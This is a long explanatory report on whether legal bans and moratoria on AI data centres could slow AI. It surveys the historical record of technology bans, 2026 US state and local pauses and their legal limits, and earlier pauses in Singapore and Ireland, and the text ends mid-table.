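# Banning AI data centres by law: whether it could stop the technology, and the record of past bans

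## What a ban on data centres would forbid, and what counts as stopping a technology

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data or run software for other people. Email, banking records and streamed films all depend on them. In recent years companies have built much larger ones to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 US lawmakers, governors and voters began to pause or ban construction of large data centres, and a bill in Congress would freeze AI data centres nationwide. Some sponsors of these measures worry about power bills and water, while others want to slow AI itself. Governments have tried many times to stop a technology by law, with mixed results, and writers who have studied that history disagree about its lessons.

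A ban forbids something with no end date, a moratorium forbids it for a time or until some condition is met, and a phase-out lowers the permitted amount in steps.

### Inside an AI data centre

Rows of tall cabinets called racks fill the halls of an AI data centre. Each rack holds graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, a standard rack from Nvidia, the leading maker, is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about what 100 American homes use. Racks in other data centres commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Air cannot carry off the heat from an AI rack, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers release it outdoors. The chillers show up on satellite pictures,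 which makes a large site hard to hide.

People in the industry measure a data centre by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 MW, which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average (about 800 MW).

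Companies use these machines for two jobs. Training builds a model by having chips work through a vast body of data and adjust the model's billions of numbers, called parameters. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. The most advanced ("frontier") models take around 10²⁶ calculations to train, while one answer takes roughly 10¹⁴, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, so a single training run needs as much arithmetic as a trillion answers. Companies run hundreds of thousands of GPUs together to finish training in a reasonable time. Experiments and abandoned models use several times more compute (the amount of calculation) than the final training run.

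AI training is concentrated in a few places because the chips have to exchange results after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take if the chips sat in people's homes. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 rounds of updates. Over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits a second, each round would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

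Engineers have found ways for chips to exchange less data during training. One method, DiLoCo, lets each group of chips run up to 500 steps before sharing anything, with little loss in quality, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a version for data centres far apart. Even so, at the end of 2025 the largest models trained over the public internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Compute for internet training was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold at the frontier. The gap would close in five and a half years if both rates held, but Epoch AI thought volunteers and small firms were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

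A large company that links its own sites is a nearer prospect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term distributed training for one organisation coordinating chips in distant places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run across 23 sites linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre, and judges it feasible. A ban in one state would not prevent this, because the company could build in other states. A size limit that applied everywhere might, because the 23 sites would average more than 400 MW each, far above the 50 MW threshold in New York's 2026 order.

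Companies have even less need to run inference in a particular place. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a long answer, so users hardly notice where the computers are. If a state bans data centres, its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other companies' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. A ban on building data centres would affect these uses as well as frontier training.

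### What a law can forbid

A law can forbid a site, a piece of equipment, a product, a use, or research. The US pauses on data centres forbid new sites. *Moratorium Nation*, an inventory of these pauses, lists 222, most of which run for 6 to 12 months. Such laws leave existing data centres alone, and those become more useful as methods improve. Algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt. If that rate held for three years, the same chips could reach a capability that takes 27 times as much compute today.

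Other proposals cover equipment, use and research together. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes moving every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracking the production of new chips. It would also set a training compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of operations used to train any one model. Running existing models would stay legal. The plan would restrict research that makes AI more capable or helps people train models on scattered chips, because that research would weaken the other limits.

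A ban on a use is harder to enforce than a ban on a kind of site. An inspector can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre that trains an AI model may look the same as one that updates a search engine, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A ban on a product, such as a chemical in a spray can, is between the two in difficulty, because officials can test what shops sell.

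Iglesias Keller and Appelman (2026) find in *An anatomy of digital technology bans* that bans on digital technologies "rarely amount to complete prohibitions".

### Four outcomes and five questions

Four words describe what can happen to a technology after a law forbids it.

- Stopped: the activity ends and does not reappear elsewhere while the law lasts. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.
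- Delayed: the activity happens, but later than it would have. Researchers ran the first trial that deliberately infected volunteers to test a Covid vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.
- Displaced: the activity moves to a place that the law does not reach. Italy closed its nuclear plants and imports electricity from French reactors.
- Unaffected: the activity goes on in the same place at much the same pace. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them.

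Whether a ban counts as stopping a technology depends on the scale considered. A county moratorium can stop one building while the project moves to the next county and AI is unaffected. For sponsors who want to slow AI, the relevant measure is how fast the most advanced models improve anywhere in the world.

Five questions make it possible to compare laws as different as a zoning rule and an arms treaty.

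1. What did the law forbid, and who made it? A county, a national parliament and a group of treaty states have very different reach.
2. How many suppliers were there? Governments can watch a few large firms more easily than thousands of small ones. AI scores well here: at several stages of the chip supply chain only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work, as Heninger notes in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*.
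3. Did a substitute exist? A substitute is another product or method that meets the same need, and where there is one, people lose less by obeying.
4. Could anyone see a breach? Outdoor chillers are visible from space, but the calculations inside the building are not.
5. What happened, and for how long? An honest answer includes a guess about what would have happened without the law.

### The dispute over past bans

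The best-known pessimist about bans is the technology writer Kevin Kelly. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he describes searching for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last 1,000 years. He counted official injunctions by nations, cultures or religious groups, but not those by individuals or small localities, and found about 40. A few early ones lasted a long time, such as those on exploration ships in Ming China (three centuries) and silk reeling in Italy (200 years). Later ones were shorter. Kelly concludes that "prohibitions are in effect postponements", which can delay one version of a technology but cannot eliminate the technology.

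Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted includes only those that have ended, which produces some of the decline. A ban that began 300 years before Kelly drew the chart could have lasted up to 300 years. One that began 30 years before could have lasted 30 at most, and if it was still in force, it is not on the chart. So the chart would slope downward towards the present even if governments had become no quicker to drop their bans. Kelly leaves open whether the bans worked while they lasted, calling that a much harder question. Kelly's definition of a ban would also exclude a county's moratorium on data centres.

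Kelly adds that bans rarely last much longer than the ordinary life of the product. But a ban that covers a product's whole useful life has kept it off the market.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, makes the opposite case in *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog. Maas collects technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and a later count found about 160 candidates. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered ended without a bomb. The Soviet Union dropped an early version of the internet. Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built.

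Maas thinks that even a long list of stopped technologies leaves some out, because people remember cancelled projects less than weapons that exist and treaties that failed. Later readers may also assume that a technology was never built because it could not have worked, when the real reason was that officials feared the risk or the cost.

That argument is sound as far as it goes, but some of the abandoned projects really were bad ideas, and the surviving records often don't show which. The list also includes cases that don't show lawmakers what a statute can do. Electric cars held an equal share of the US market in the 1900s and then declined, partly because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, and bureaucratic quarrels delayed India's bomb. Mechanised sawmills are a more relevant case, because inventors in England left them alone for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament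 had outlawed them. In the notes to *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a version of the essay for an online forum, Maas calls the project "in-progress" and says that many cases need more analysis. The two collections also disagree about Japan's ban on guns, which Kelly says lasted a century and Maas says lasted 250 years.

AI Impacts uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three investigated cases: nuclear power in some countries, vaccine trials that infect volunteers, and geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example with reflective particles high in the air). Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year, yet opposition from scientists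 and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. But it is unclear who would have received the money, and AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show people resisting a strong temptation. The benefits of AI, by contrast, go to identifiable companies. Since the project includes only cases of restraint, it can show that restraint happens but not how often it fails.

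Jeffrey Heninger concludes from the same research that a ban or heavy regulation can halt progress in one industry for decades. Regulation made new nuclear plants uneconomic in the United States for about 45 years, and Heninger argues that this held back nuclear research worldwide, while the rest of the economy carried on. Fewer plants meant less practice, so costs did not fall as they usually do with a new technology. Heninger also argues that laws prevent invention far more easily than they prevent copying. If so, a ban on AI data centres could more easily prevent better models, which still require large training runs, than stop the spread of the useful models that already exist, which anyone with a copy can move as software.

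In most of these cases, the technology also lacked AI's immediate rewards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a global halt, concedes that earlier technologies often promised modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be very useful to companies and armies before a halt would be needed.

All these collections start from technologies that somebody did restrain, but many campaigns fail before that point. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes how Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe, complained to the ruler of Venice about the printing press in the 1470s, without success. It also covers the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital offence. In both cases, the article argues, the people who gained from cheaper books or cloth far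 outnumbered those who lost their trade. Neither campaign's demands became law, so these cases offer little evidence of how a ban works once it is in force. Kelly's list also includes trades that succeeded, such as the French cloth-makers whose government banned machine-made cotton.

An essay on an online forum reaches a more hopeful result about the effect of protest. It estimates that protest raised the chance of Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 percentage points, and that of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. These ranges are informed guesses. The author, who has taken part in protests against AI, spent only a few hours on each case and chose only cases in which protesters had some success.

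Transformer concedes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have far more influence over politics and the press than weavers had in the Luddites' time. Opponents of data centres have already got further than the Luddites did. *Moratorium Nation* finds moratoria in 30 US states.

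## State and local pauses on data centres in the United States

Towns and counties passed nearly all of these moratoria. In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in any state to pass one, voting to bar permits for large data centres until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings. Mills said she would have signed it with that exemption, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

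New York's legislature followed on 4 June, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). For one year, the Act would stop state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for them, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the Act. On 14 July she issued a narrower order pausing some state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. Her staff called the bill complicated and said the state needed to act sooner, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*.

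Hochul made the order a key part of her re-election campaign and won in November. She had not yet decided on the bill by 23 November and has until the end of the year to do so, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Technology firms strongly oppose the bill. Its supporters rallied on 2 December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

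On 8 September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, halted leases, sales and permits for new data centres on state-owned land until July 2027. Her office said that the state "currently lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). A month later she told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres, also until July 2027. Most very large data centres need those permits even on private land, so the effect comes close to a statewide moratorium, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

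More states will consider pauses in 2027. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to order one on her first day in office. Legislators there are discussing a moratorium of about 18 months, and a few want an outright ban, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, called for a pause in September, and legislators from both parties have filed proposals. A Republican senator wants the pause to last until the end of 2027, while a Democratic representative wants it to run through 2028 and cover data centres of 20 MW or more, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch* (2026). In Virginia, Senator Russet Perry has drafted a three-year moratorium that would start in July 2027, Potomac Local reports. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports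 a pause until legislators write rules, according to Hafeez in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*.

Most of these politicians give local reasons. Perry cites rising electricity bills and power lines near homes and schools, and Hochul cites bills, water and noise. A few also object to AI itself. At a meeting in Syracuse in November, New York state senator Rachel May described AI as "technology that we cannot control" and said that it would probably put millions of people out of work, according to WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026). These reasons affect how long a pause is likely to last, because officials who worry about power bills can lift it once data centres pay for their own power, but a senator who distrusts AI would still have a reason to keep it.

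### Which approval each pause withholds

A company needs several approvals before it can build a data centre. Local officials decide whether the land can be used for one, the state issues permits for pollution and water use, and utilities agree to supply electricity and water. Each pause withholds one or more of these approvals.

New York's order tells the state environmental agency to set aside applications for discretionary permits, which officials are free to refuse. These permits cover areas such as wetlands, air pollution and stormwater, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause lasts until a second agency finishes a study of the industry's effects. Hochul has said that this will take about a year, but according to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, the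 order sets no deadline. The order exempts data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and any project whose application the environmental agency had marked complete before 14 July.

Developers can still build projects that need no discretionary state permit or that qualify for a general permit, which the state grants to any applicant who meets standard conditions. Towns can also continue to issue their own permits. Davis Polk suggested that clients consider redesigning a project to stay under 50 MW or claiming an exemption. Dividing a campus into 49 MW pieces would not avoid the pause, because the order counts buildings on the same or adjoining sites together. The legislature's 20 MW threshold would make redesign harder.

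During Oregon's nine-month pause, staff at the state's environmental agency keep working on each draft permit until it is ready for public comment and only then stop, an agency spokesperson told OPB for *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026). Some applications could therefore be nearly finished when the pause ends, and those projects would be delayed by less than nine months.

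Towns and counties more often use their power over land use. Coweta County, Georgia, paused data centres for 180 days, the minimum that the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends in *Bans and Moratoriums*. Groton, Connecticut, imposed a one-year pause on data centres larger than 5,000 square feet and later permanently banned those larger than 12,500.

Other places withhold utilities. Eagan, Minnesota, stopped new large electrical connections, and a utility authority owned by several towns did the same for water and sewer connections, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Perry's bill in Virginia would combine all of these methods. It would forbid towns and counties to approve a data centre that needs rezoning, a special permit or a site plan, and forbid the state to license one or let it connect to the grid.

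A loosely worded pause on data centres can hold up other construction. Oregon's transport department set aside 20 applications to lay fibre-optic cable for broadband because Governor Kotek's order on state land covers rights of way, according to D'Attaray (2026) in *Oregon Governor's New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects*.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* (2026) counts 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) counts 47. All three report only one defeat for limits, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

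Ohio had more ballot measures on data centres than any other state. Sunbury passed a ban on large data centres with 79% of the vote, and Perry approved restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Many of the measures amend a city's charter to forbid data centres above 25 MW, though Urbana set its limit at 7.5 MW.

The 25 MW threshold is meant to exempt ordinary data centres and cover the giant ones. Critics quoted in National Law Review say it is hard to measure and relies on old figures for facility size. It would still cover much more than New York's order does. A Harvard-led study of more than 400 hyperscale data centres (the largest class) found an average capacity of 40 MW, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one U.S. state* (2026). A site of that size would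 be illegal in Sunbury, but New York's pause would not apply to it. The study covers May 2024 to April 2025, and developers have since proposed far larger sites.

Polls, like the votes, show opposition to data centres. In a March Gallup poll cited in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers*, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Nearly two-thirds of likely voters in Oregon favoured a temporary ban, and more than 70% opposed a data centre near their home, according to KLCC's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The NBC question combines AI with data centres, and the others are about buildings nearby, so none of these polls shows how many people want AI development itself to stop.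 Ohio voters told WVXU about their electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret.

The votes mostly affect future projects. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, the fifth-highest number in the country, and those with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU. In Piqua, city commissioners approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta a year before voters banned any above 25 MW. Voters also removed three commissioners. The city told WYSO that it did not know whether the ban affected Meta's project (*Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*, 2026). Sunbury's ban is more likely to have an effect, because Amazon's $2 billion project there was still at the proposal stage.

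A volunteer group, Conserve Ohio, is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would apply the 25 MW limit throughout Ohio. It hopes to put the amendment on the 2027 ballot. A statewide limit would be much stronger than the city bans, because a developer that Sunbury turns away can now try another town.

### Projects blocked, delayed or moved

Data Center Watch, which tracks campaigns against data centres, publishes the most widely used measure of what local opposition has achieved. Its *Q1 2026* report (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. That is roughly as much as in all of 2025.

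This figure is hard to turn into an amount of lost computing. The public summary gives a single total for blocked and delayed projects, and the details of each project are in a report that Data Center Watch sells. A project that opens six months late counts the same as one that its developer abandons. A blocked project may also reappear in the next county under another name, while its full value stays in the total. The dollar figures are announced budgets, and companies would never have finished some of the projects they announce. The count covers protests, petitions and lost votes as well as moratoria, so the pauses account for only part of it. New York's and Oregon's pauses came later in the year.

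In March Kotek intervened against a data centre on state land in Salem, Oregon. The developers submitted plans to build it on private land instead, just before the city council met to consider a moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The threat of a pause can make companies hurry. New Mexico state senator Carrie Hamblen told KRWG that data-centre companies are rushing into communities before legislators write rules for them. Virginia's bill, if it passes, would give developers until July 2027 to win approvals.

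Opponents of the pauses expect projects to move to other states. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, said a year's wait would encourage companies to invest elsewhere, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes the same prediction. Both want the pauses to end, and neither names a project that has moved. But the prediction is plausible, because a data centre in another state can do nearly all the same work. Relocation is a greater difficulty for the pauses than enforcement, since few companies build at this scale and their sites are easy to see.

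### Whether the pauses fall where companies want to build

The Harvard-led study found 142 hyperscale data centres in Virginia, 56 in Oregon and 38 in Ohio, together more than half of all those it identified. Oregon is the only one of the three with a statewide pause. Virginia has Perry's draft bill, and Ohio has 125 local moratoria (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*) and 200 or more projects.

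Hochul's order probably affects well over six projects, but far fewer than the requests to connect to the state's grid suggest. New York had 148 data centres in February and only six more in planning, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Reason, which suggest that the industry had mostly gone elsewhere before the pause. According to the order, however, by May developers had asked the state's grid operator to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres, as much as a dozen campuses the size of Amazon's in Indiana, and more than 8 GW of those requests had arrived in 2025 alone. A connection request costs far less than a site with permits, and developers often file requests in several places before they choose one. WXXI News expects the order to hold up a 500 MW data centre that Stream Data Centers wants to build in Genesee County, between Buffalo and Rochester.

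Oregon's pause affects an area where companies were building data centres quickly. Umatilla County, in eastern Oregon, has 22 data centres, most of them hyperscale. In neighbouring Morrow County, Amazon runs four and has local approval for 10 more, according to KLCC. The pause can delay those 10 if they still need state pollution permits.

The city of Umatilla declared a state of emergency on 20 October because of "widespread financial loss". Oregon law allows this, but Heatmap knew of no earlier case of a city doing so over a pause on data centres (*A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency*, 2026). On 11 November the city and the county asked a judge to make the state resume work on permits.

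Their estimates of the damage vary. The city expected to lose $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water works, and the court petition also cites $1.2 billion in private investment under negotiation. TechRadar's *Oregon city declares 'state of emergency' after statewide ban* reports a city estimate of more than $5 billion in investment at risk. All these figures come from governments that want the pause lifted, and the city's reserves are at a record high. Still, the protest suggests that Kotek's order stopped something. Amazon also objected, saying the pause could cost Oregon billions of dollars in planned investment.

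Officials in other parts of the state want limits, and Hillsboro, west of Portland, imposed its own 120-day suspension in July. Local moratoria tend to appear where residents already object, but a state government can overrule places that profit from data centres, as Kotek did.

Pauses may also benefit companies that have already built. National Law Review reports that data centres with power and final approvals are becoming more valuable because new competitors face more obstacles, and that the owners of these data centres may be able to charge higher rents. Amazon has more than a dozen hyperscale data centres in eastern Oregon, so a one-year pause there could delay its expansion but make its existing sites more valuable.

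### Legal limits on a pause

Towns and counties have only the powers that their state gives them. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota expressly let local governments adopt moratoria, according to Legal 500. Elsewhere a town may have to rely on its general power to protect health and safety, and courts disagree about how far that power extends. Many courts have also held that a council cannot suspend an ordinance by resolution, which is a lesser kind of act.

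In early May, officials in Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium on new data centres outside the county's towns. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court, arguing that Texas counties have no power to adopt such a moratorium and that this one had made its purchase rights worthless. The county repealed the moratorium and now requires developers to disclose a project's effects on traffic, infrastructure and resources before they go ahead, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). The law firm, which advises investors, thinks the quick repeal supports the company's argument, but no court had ruled on it. The new procedure can still slow a project and raise its cost.

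Governors face a similar challenge. The petition from Umatilla argues that Kotek changed no rule when she ordered the pause, so the agency must keep judging each application on its merits. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists the scope of the governor's authority among the unsettled questions about New York's order. A legislature has much wider powers, which is one reason for the sponsors of New York's bill to want it signed.

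Courts often accept a moratorium of up to about 12 months while officials write rules, but scrutinise longer ones more closely, according to a Legal 500 article. A permanent local ban on all data centres would almost certainly fail, according to the same article, because towns generally may not exclude a lawful business altogether. The Ohio charter amendments have no end date, but most forbid only larger data centres, and courts have not yet decided whether that limit makes them lawful.

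A pause may also come too late to stop a particular project. The doctrine of vested rights protects a project that its owner had already begun, or had approval for, when the rules changed. States disagree about when that protection starts. In some, a builder who has land and a permit is protected only after starting physical work. Data-centre developers spend heavily on land, engineering and power contracts before they break ground, so they could lose a lot under that rule.

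Thor Equities sued Urbana, Ohio, in June because the city changed its zoning and adopted a moratorium after the company had applied to build a 460,000-square-foot data centre. The company has offered the city $50 million for permission to build, and the city could owe more than $100 million if it keeps fighting the lawsuit and loses, according to WYSO. The council has postponed its vote on the offer three times. Meanwhile, 76% of voters approved the 7.5 MW ban, and nobody has said how it affects the case.

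Developers can also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires governments to pay for private property they take. A rule that leaves land with no economic use can count as a taking. A less severe rule can also count, depending on how a court weighs the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Temporary pauses are harder to challenge on this ground. In 2002, in a dispute over building around Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium was not automatically a taking. The Hill County company has made both kinds of claim. The possible bill may be enough to make a small town end a pause before any judge rules.

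Preemption, the rule that a higher government's valid law overrides a lower one's, limits how states and cities can pause data centres. In Eagan, the developer argues that the city cannot regulate electricity demand because Minnesota gave that power to a state commission. A city that used its zoning powers instead would be less vulnerable to that argument. Congress could also override state pauses, though in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a state's moratorium on nuclear plants.

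A permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 speeds up federal reviews, allows less time for environmental lawsuits, limits who can bring them and makes it harder for courts to halt construction. Some communities may have fewer ways to stop projects, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). AP mentions no provision that cancels state or local moratoria.

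A state's pause might not cover data centres on federal land. Federal facilities generally do not need state permits unless Congress requires them, as AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* explains. Congress has required them for air pollution, so a pause on air permits like Oregon's might apply to a federal site where local zoning could not. This matters most in the West, where towns such as Boulder City, Nevada, border federal land. A private company that leases federal land may have less protection from state law than a federal agency does.

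### Oversight instead of a pause

Brookings accepts that a moratorium can give a community time to decide what it wants, but argues that it "will not slow the national momentum" behind projects already under way. It would rather have states require companies to disclose their water and power use, protect other customers from higher bills, and enforce agreements that benefit the host community. It also urges legislators to resist "the impulse to stop technology". Robert Atkinson, who writes for a think tank that promotes innovation, says in *Time for an 18-Month Moratorium on Data Center Moratoriums* (2026) that the pause in Montgomery County, Maryland, will do little for the environment and will deter investment.

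Some of what Brookings wants has begun to happen. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI signed a pledge at the White House to pay for their own power and grid connections, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. Under the December permitting law, regulators will also require new data centres either to plan to pay for the extra electricity demand or to build their own supply. If companies comply, people will have less reason to blame data centres for their electricity bills, and many pauses will lose their main justification.

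Many sponsors see no conflict between a pause and oversight. New Mexico state senator Jeff Steinborn says legislators need a moratorium to have time to set ground rules. Another legislator there thinks writing the regulations could take 18 to 24 months, and without a pause companies could build throughout that time. This is a good answer to Brookings in states with many applications and few rules. It is weaker where the largest projects already have their permits, because the new rules may come too late to shape them. To address this, the drafters of the New Mexico bill may apply some requirements to existing data centres.

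Other sponsors reject the bargain, including New Mexico representative Micaela Lara Cadena, who told KRWG, "Voters did not ask us for guardrails. Voters don't want data centers." She suspects that colleagues who helped bring a 1,400-acre AI campus for Oracle and OpenAI to the state now back a moratorium to weaken what follows it.

So far most governments that have paused data centres are preparing to allow them again under new rules. Kotek's advisers have proposed that Oregon's data centres run entirely on clean energy, stay at least 1,500 feet from homes and schools, and receive smaller tax breaks, according to Baumhardt in *Oregon Governor's Advisers Recommend More Regulations, Smaller Tax Breaks For Data Centers*. Daniel Innis, the Republican behind New Hampshire's shorter pause, expects that once the state has settled its terms, "we'll be able to green-light some of these things".

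## Data-centre pauses in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands

Most of the US pauses are too recent to show much about their effects. Singapore and Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and in 2021 Ireland's energy regulator set rules that had much the same effect around Dublin. The governments were responding to shortages of electricity, and in Singapore and Amsterdam also of land, rather than trying to slow AI.

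### Singapore

Singapore's government told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing the growth of data centres. Data centres use a lot of land, water and energy and add to the country's carbon emissions, according to the state's Economic Development Board. Builders still finished some existing projects and expansions during the pause, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres*.

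Singapore lifted the pause in 2022 but made companies compete for a fixed amount of capacity. Officials judged proposals on their energy efficiency, their carbon emissions, and what they would add to Singapore's international connections and wider economy. They selected four of more than 20 proposals, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). The winners, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, shared about 80 MW. They promised liquid cooling throughout, a platinum rating under Singapore's green-building scheme, more undersea cable capacity, and investment in Singapore beyond the data centres themselves.

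The award came in July 2023, so companies with no project under way in 2019 had waited four years for a chance at new capacity. EDB hoped to allot more within 12 to 18 months. The second call, for 200 MW plus an extra amount for projects that use green energy, took applications until March 2026, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. Without that extra amount, the two rounds total 280 MW, little more than a quarter of what Amazon's Indiana campus can draw. EDB cited demand for AI computing as a reason to release more capacity, so the AI boom helped loosen Singapore's limits.

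Some of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the border. Scarce land, strict planning and environmental rules led global technology firms to look there, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. The pause can't account for all of Johor's growth, because some companies would have gone there anyway for cheaper sites. Building a data centre in Singapore cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo. But for four years, even companies willing to pay Singapore's prices had almost no way to add a new site there.

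Singapore's government kept a small amount of high-value computing at home and seems to have expected companies to do some of the rest abroad. When EDB listed the merits of the winning bids, it included their links to offshore data centres that would "complement Singapore's capacity".

### Ireland's unofficial moratorium

Ireland's regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, considered an open moratorium and rejected it. In June 2021 it set out three options: keep the existing rules, stop connecting data centres for several years, or make the grid operators assess each application against fixed criteria. It expected demand to outstrip supply quickly if it kept the existing rules, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The CRU's 3 criteria for the connection of data centres*. A moratorium would have contradicted the government's policy of favouring data centres, so in November 2021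 the regulator chose the criteria.

Grid operators had to ask whether the site was in a "constrained" area, where the network had little spare capacity, whether the applicant could provide generators or batteries to match its demand, and whether it could cut its use on request. If the answers did not satisfy the operator, it had to stop processing the application. EirGrid, which runs the national grid, classed greater Dublin as constrained. In January 2022 it confirmed that it would connect no new data centres there for the foreseeable future, apart from those already in the pipeline, according to RTÉ's *No new data centres for the capital for the foreseeable future*. The law firm Philip Lee calls the result a "de facto moratorium" and says about 97% of Ireland's data-centre capacity is in greater Dublin.

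The rules seem to have worked very much like a moratorium, although the government told the Oireachtas (2024), Ireland's parliament, that they "did not constitute a moratorium on new data centre connections". Ministers told the Oireachtas (2023) that EirGrid signed six connection agreements with data centres in 2021, more than in any other year since 2010, and none in 2022. By June 2025 only one new data centre had won a contract under the criteria, according to EirGrid and SONI's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035*.

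Yet the electricity that data centres used kept rising, as figures from the CSO, Ireland's statistics office, show.

| Year | Data centres' use (GWh) | Share of national electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% |
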